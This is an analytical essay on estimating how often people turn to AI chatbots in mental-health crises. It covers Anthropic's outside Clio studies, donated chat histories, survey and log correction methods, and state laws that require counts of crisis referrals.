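*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that independent evaluators have mostly had to accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports without being able to check them. In 2026, however, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A Stanford lab studied how people work with Claude, and an Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, saves. None of the three studies was designed to measure how often people use Claude in a crisis.

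The groups chose their own questions and could publish results that made Anthropic look bad. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. It published the totals it gave the groups, so others can check the groups' conclusions against the same figures.

But the groups could not read any of the Claude conversations or run Clio themselves, so they couldn't measure how often its labels were wrong. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had led to misleading descriptions, but Oxford could not check this against the conversations.

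Anthropic also removed or edited some clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. These clusters made up between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. In a study of crisis use, the same rule could exclude conversations in which people disguised a question about suicide as fiction.

In a separate privacy test, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters. It failed, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not rule out their attack, because Anthropic discounted planted conversations in its threat model. In response to the audit, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would improve privacy but make Clio even less useful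 for studying rare crises.

A second project, MHUsage, describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, released the dataset in August 2026. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns instead of conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic when it tested how 77 versions of AI models respond to people in crisis.

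Transluce published over 50,000 simulated conversations, along with the scores and scoring rules, so anyone can check how it judged the models' responses. It also released a template of its legal agreements with the companies. But Transluce received no real conversations, so it could not check whether the companies had found the right ones or described them accurately. Realistic simulations need examples of what people in crisis say. Estimating prevalence also requires knowing how many conversations the companies scanned and how many relevant ones they missed.

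### Whether people agreed to be studied

People who confide in a chatbot during a crisis have agreed to take part in research only by accepting terms they probably never read. They may object to being counted at all, even if nobody can identify them. Differential privacy does not resolve this objection, because it limits what others can learn about a person but does not require that person's consent.

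It also doesn't protect groups. If a company reported that speakers of a small language were twice as likely as others to be suicidal, the finding could stigmatise people who had never used a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this risk and accept that some users may find Clio invasive. They say they sought feedback from civil society organisations and changed their approach in response.

Companies can reply that they have told users about the analysis. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the company may share aggregate findings with the public, but it is a help page that users have to find. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews more specifically that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use. *Evaluating Support Quality and Personal Information Exposure in Mental-Health Conversations with LLMs*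 (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, notes that little empirical work has examined how users understand the privacy risks.

A clear notice would also have to explain that these tools have uses besides research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts.

A stronger reply is that nobody can measure the harm chatbots do without data. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, points to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The public knows about those conversations only because his family looked for them and sued. The organisation argues that it shouldn't take a death and a lawsuit to learn how chatbots affect people. This is a good argument for counting crises, but it doesn't justify letting researchers read the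 conversations.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chats. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends that AI companies build tools for this. Donated transcripts can be very informative about individual cases. *DelusionEval* (2026), for example, tests models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. But researchers can't tell how common such harm is from a sample of people who reported it and agreed to share their chats.

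Requiring consent for every count would also distort the estimate. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis, and 10% of them agree to the analysis, compared with 20% of other users. The measured share would be about 0.075%, half the true figure. If the company instead included everyone by default, and 20% of users in crisis and 5% of other users opted out, it would measure about 0.13%.

A clear notice with an easy way to opt out is a reasonable compromise when the analysis produces only a noisy yes-or-no count and no one reads individual chats. If people will read the conversations, even to check the classifier, the case for asking permission first is much stronger.

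## Checking methods against each other and combining them

Some people who donate their chats also fill in a questionnaire, so researchers can compare each person's answers with their chats. These linked studies are small and rely on volunteers, but they provide the most direct check on surveys and logs.

### Answers and conversations from the same people

In 2025, OpenAI and MIT ran an early study of this kind, which linked about 4,000 survey responses to automated labels of the respondents' ChatGPT conversations. It is now mostly of historical interest because the models and their users have changed so much. Researchers outside OpenAI have since linked surveys to donated chat histories.

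In the largest recent example, Sehgal and colleagues collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people in the US, UK and Canada. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, eight questions about depressive symptoms in the past two weeks. Among the 195 people with moderate or worse symptoms, an average of 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among the other 571. Loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2% of conversations in the group with moderate or worse symptoms, compared with 0.8% in the other group.

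The team also tested whether a statistical model could identify people with these symptoms from the text. The best AUROC was 0.591, meaning the model gave a randomly chosen person with symptoms a higher score than a randomly chosen person without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its default setting, the model identified 48.7% of the people with symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34.1% had symptoms, compared with about 25% if people were picked at random.

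A company could not use the average shares to estimate how many of its users are depressed either. If the shares of 5.7% and 3.1% held for all its users, then

share with symptoms = (overall mental health share − 3.1%) / (5.7% − 3.1%)

An overall share of 3.8% would mean 27% of users had symptoms, while 4.3% would mean 46%. An error of half a percentage point in labelling conversations would therefore change the estimate by 19 points.

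The questionnaire and the histories also cover different periods. The typical participant had used ChatGPT in 13 different months, but the PHQ-8 covers only two weeks. When Sehgal and colleagues looked only at the 14 days before the survey, the gap was similar (6.7% versus 3.2%), but 128 participants had no conversations in that period.

The study compared conversations with symptoms, so it can't show how many people deny using a chatbot for support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of Character.AI users, came closer. Of 1,131 US adults, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

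These figures don't show that most users were hiding something. A person can truthfully give entertainment as their main reason and still have done one romantic roleplay. The labels were also broad, and the one for emotional and social support applied to 80.3% of the donated sessions. To measure concealment, the survey would have to ask whether the person had ever done what the classifier looks for.

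Measuring underreporting directly also requires surveying the same people whose chats the researchers hold. In Sehgal and colleagues' study of AI help on Prolific, the 11.3% who admitted using it and the 68.4% whose histories showed it came from different samples. The researchers could have put the survey question to the 408 people who donated their histories. The results also differ greatly depending on whether one counts people or submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the donors' 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the donors accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

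### Who donates, and who is in public collections

People with something to hide have the most reason to refuse to donate their chats. Donors also come largely from websites where people do paid tasks. Sehgal and colleagues' study of depressive symptoms accepted only people who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had completed more than ten Prolific studies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their donors through a similar site, Clickworker. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is based on the same donors, notes that the data exclude people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini.

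Researchers can partly correct for this selection if everyone answers the survey before deciding whether to donate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents report confiding in a chatbot, and 20% of them donate their chats, compared with 40% of the others. That gives 40 donors who reported it and 320 who didn't, so the share among donors is 11% instead of 20%. Weighting each of the 40 by 5 and each of the 320 by 2.5 restores the 20% share. The weights can't correct for people who confide in a chatbot but deny it in the survey and don't donate their chats.

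*Bowling with ChatGPT* did not allow this correction, because its 300 participants had to share their conversations before taking the survey. In the Prolific study, 425 of 767 people who had already donated chats later agreed to share their work records. Those who refused used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This similarity is only mildly reassuring, because people who use ChatGPT equally often can tell it very different things.

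Selection is stronger in public collections of chat logs. WildChat, for example, offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their logs. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who know researchers are watching may behave differently. People who also have a private account may use it instead when they are in crisis.

Yan and colleagues built their own collection from 142,808 conversations that people had published as links, most of them with ChatGPT. They found the links through the Internet Archive. The team argues that the behaviour in these conversations is natural because people decide to share them only after they are over. But few people would publish a conversation about wanting to die. If the true share of such conversations were 0.15%, and people published them a twentieth as often as others, a collection of this size would contain about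 11 of them instead of 214.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. The tool screens for toxic content, which is not the same as distress, but the twofold gap shows that how researchers collect conversations affects what they find. Public collections are useful for developing classifiers and comparing definitions, as McBain and colleagues did with WildChat, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common crisis use is among all users.

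### What a linked sample can reveal

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey about whether they sought emotional support from a chatbot in the past year and also share their logs for that year. In the survey, 150 people say they did. According to their logs, 180 people did, and 120 people are in both groups.

| | Logs show use | Logs show none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported use | 120 | 30 | 150 |
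| Reported none | 60 | 790 | 850 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 people whose logs show the use, 60 (33%) did not report it in the survey, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 40%. Of the 150 who reported the use, 30 (20%) have no sign of it in their logs.

Some of the 60 people may have forgotten rather than lied, and the classifier may have flagged others by mistake. If reviewers read these people's conversations and found that 20 of the 60 were false alarms, the hidden share would fall to 40 out of 160, or 25%.

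The survey can be wrong too, since some of the 30 may have wrongly answered yes. Others may have answered correctly but confided in a different app, deleted the conversation, or written messages the classifier missed.

If every case is genuine, at least 210 people sought support. The overlap formula for two lists gives a total of 225, but it assumes that people who deny in a survey that they sought support are no more likely than others to delete their chats. If shame leads people to do both, the total is higher, and with an odds ratio of 3 between the two sources it would be 255.

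Whether the 30 were real users matters even more if researchers want to use the linked sample to correct a larger survey. Suppose 10% of adults in a national survey report the use. If the 30 are real users whom the logs missed, then 150 of the 210 users in the linked sample reported their use, or 71%, and the national estimate should rise to 14%. If the 30 are false yeses, then 120 of 180 users reported use, but so did 30 of 820 non-users. The Rogan–Gladen correction then leaves the national estimate at about 10%, because the false yeses offset the users who didn't report their use. Asking the 30 which app they used, and when, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

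### How the methods compare

The table lists the main methods. Its "lowest workable prevalence" is the prevalence at which likely errors reach about half of the estimate, given sample sizes and error rates like those in the earlier examples. These limits are rules of thumb, and a badly run study will have a higher limit.

| Method | Usual direction of bias | Variance inflation | Lowest workable prevalence | Cost | Who can run it |
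|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct survey | Too low for common use that people hide, often too high for rare use | 1 to 2 | 2% | Low | Anyone with access to a good panel |
| Randomized response | Too high if people answer at random | 6 at a prevalence of 20%, 77 at 1% | 10% | Moderate | Survey teams with time to teach the procedure |
| List experiment | Either way, depending on how careless people answer | 25 at a prevalence of 20%, 400 at 1% | 10%, with double lists and 5,000 people | High, because of the sample size | Survey teams |
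| Respondent-driven sampling | Unpredictable, and misses isolated users | 5 to 10 | 10% of a connected group | Moderate | Teams with contacts in the group |
| Network scale-up | Far too low if friends don't know | Can be below 1, before correcting for visibility | Unsuitable for private use | Moderate | Survey teams |
| Classifier alone | Too high for rare use, too low for common use | Random error is negligible in large logs | 0.2% if specificity is 99.9%, 2% if it is 99% | Low | The company |
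| Classifier with human checks of flagged and unflagged chats | Too low, because users leave things out or disguise them | About 0.2, compared with reading a random sample | 0.1%, if people read 10,000 chats | High | The company, or auditors it admits |
| Capture-recapture | Too low if the detectors miss the same cases | Depends on the overlap | No fixed limit, but needs dozens of shared cases | Moderate | The company |
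| Donated histories with a survey | Probably too low, if people in distress refuse | 1 or more, after weighting | 2%, if people check every flag | High per person | Outside researchers |

Human checks matter for donated chat histories because false alarms add up across a person's conversations, as they do in company logs. If each person had 105 conversations, roughly the median in Sehgal and colleagues' study of depressive symptoms, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 conversations would wrongly flag about 10% of people.

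No method in the table works well for both a rare crisis and a common need, and only surveys cover every service at once. A good estimate of how often people use AI for emotional support therefore starts from a survey and uses logs as a check. An estimate of suicidal planning has to start from logs with human review.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults sought emotional support from any AI chatbot at least once in 2026. In a survey of 2,000 adults, 12% say they did. A company reports, after human checks, that 3% of its adult users seek such support from its chatbot in an average week.

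Before the two figures can be compared, both must be expressed as the share of adults who seek support from any chatbot in a year. The survey figure is already in that form. If 40% of adults use the company's chatbot each week, the 3% of those users who seek support are 1.2% of all adults. Over 52 weeks, that is 62.4 person-weeks of support-seeking per 100 adults. If the average person who seeks support does so in six weeks of the year, 10.4% of adults seek it from this chatbot. If 80% of all people who seek support from a chatbot use this one at least once, the figure for all services is 10.4/0.8, or 13%.

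Next, the researcher corrects each figure for its known errors. The company has already corrected its weekly figure for classifier mistakes. The linked sample of 1,000 people provides two possible corrections to the survey's 12%. That figure becomes about 13% if the 30 people missing from the logs wrongly answered yes, and about 17% if they were real users.

Each estimate then needs a range that covers bias as well as sampling error:

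- low end = lowest plausible corrected estimate − 1.96 × its standard error
- high end = highest plausible corrected estimate + 1.96 × its standard error

For the survey, this gives a range of about 11% to 19%, though a full calculation would also include the random error in the linked sample. The random error in the company's estimate is negligible, but nobody knows exactly how often people return or how many use other services. If the average is between four and eight weeks, and the chatbot's share of support seekers is between 70% and 90%, the company's estimate ranges from about 9% to 22%.

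The two ranges agree, although the raw figures of 12% and 3% looked very different. The logs don't narrow the survey's range, but they make it more believable because the two sources have different weaknesses. The researcher could publish a range of 11% to 19%, with the assumptions behind it.

If the ranges don't overlap, averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement. Suppose the survey had given 15% with a standard error of one point, and the logs 4% with a standard error of 0.01 points. Statisticians often weight estimates by the inverse of their variance. Those weights account only for random error, so the logs would get 10,000 times the weight of the survey and the average would be 4.001%. It is better to look for the cause of the gap, perhaps a narrower definition in the logs or a popular companion app missing from them, and to publish both figures if nobody can find the cause.

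Even a crude, cheap survey can help estimate how common a rare crisis is by ruling out extreme values. The 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week could correspond to anything from 0.15% to about 7.5% over a year. Suppose 1.5% of 2,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT users say in an anonymous survey that they told it about such a plan in the past year. Some of those reports will be false, but even if all were true and half of the real cases had answered "no", the yearly share would be at most about 4% after allowing for sampling error, which rules out nearly half of the range.

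### What a published estimate should disclose

Readers can repeat this exercise only if the publisher gives them enough to work with. A published estimate should come with:

- the full target quantity, including the borderline cases it counts and the ones it excludes
- the number of people invited and the number who answered, or the number of conversations before and after each exclusion
- the exact survey question or the full instructions to the classifier, and how much of each conversation the classifier read
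- the results of human checks as counts of right and wrong labels, from the same logs and for the same definition as the estimate
- both the raw and the corrected figure, with a range for bias
- the share of people as well as of conversations, and how often the same people return
- any change in wording, classifier or product since the last estimate

None of this would reveal anything about an individual, as long as the company protects small counts, and it need not take much space. Sehgal and colleagues print nearly all the instructions for their study of depressive symptoms in an appendix, along with the number of characters the model read, so readers can judge what the labels might miss.

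Following a general reporting guideline is not enough. McBain and colleagues used STROBE, a standard checklist for observational studies, but did not report which of the classifier's outputs they had checked. Companies that adopted the three tiers proposed by McBain and colleagues would also need to publish error rates for each tier.

### What California will count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. They must describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. A referral is a notice that directs a user to a service such as a suicide hotline, and the chatbot must show one if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The office will post data from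 the reports on its website.

The number of referrals depends on the product as well as on the users. In this invented example, two services have the same number of people in crisis:

| Over one year | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, people who receive a referral | 800 | 500 |
| Referrals to each of them | 5 | 2 |
| Referrals to people not in crisis | 6,000 | 1,000 |
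| Total referrals reported | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Service A reports five times as many referrals, partly because it detects more crises and repeats its notice more often. It also shows the notice to many novelists and people worried about a friend.

To turn referrals into people, a regulator would need three more numbers:

people in crisis = number of people who received a referral × precision / recall

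Precision and recall are calculated here per person, not per message. If Service A's 6,000 mistaken referrals went to 3,000 people, and another 800 people were referred correctly, then 3,800 people received at least one referral. Precision is 800/3,800, or 21%, and recall is 80%, so the formula gives 1,000 people.

The law requires none of these numbers. It limits the report to the listed information, so a company would have to publish the number of people referred somewhere else. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't define them or require companies to report what they measure. It also doesn't require the number of users, which is needed to calculate a share. It doesn't specify whether the total should include referrals outside California.

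An earlier draft of the bill would have come closer to measuring crisis use. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. These figures would still have counted events instead of people, but showing the notice more often would not have changed them. By September 2025, the bill required companies to report referrals instead. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies objected that reporting and audits would be costly for general-purpose chatbots and bring little benefit, according to an analysis from that month (California Legislature, 2025). The final law requires the reports but not the audits.

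A second law, which California named after Adam Raine, adds protections for children but does not change the count. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the governor signed it on 10 September. The law requires independent child safety audits by 2029, though smaller companies are exempt until 2032 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Auditors will check whether companies follow the law, including its rules on responding to a crisis, but companies won't have to estimate how many children are in crisis. New rules on referring children to crisis services start in July 2027. If companies respond by showing more notices, the count for that year could rise even if no more children are in danger.

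Oregon will also require companies to post their number of referrals on their websites by 31 December each year, and Washington will require them to publish the previous year's number. Washington's rules on detecting self-harm also cover eating disorders, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Oregon's definition of a companion chatbot is narrower than the other two states', according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). The totals may therefore differ between states even if the same company reports them. If a company reports its national total in all three states, adding the totals would count every referral three times.

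The reports could still help find problems. A large service that reports almost no referrals is probably failing to detect crises, and a sudden change in a company's total is a good reason to ask what the company changed. Companies could make the figures far more informative by also publishing the number of people referred, the number of active users and the results of human checks.
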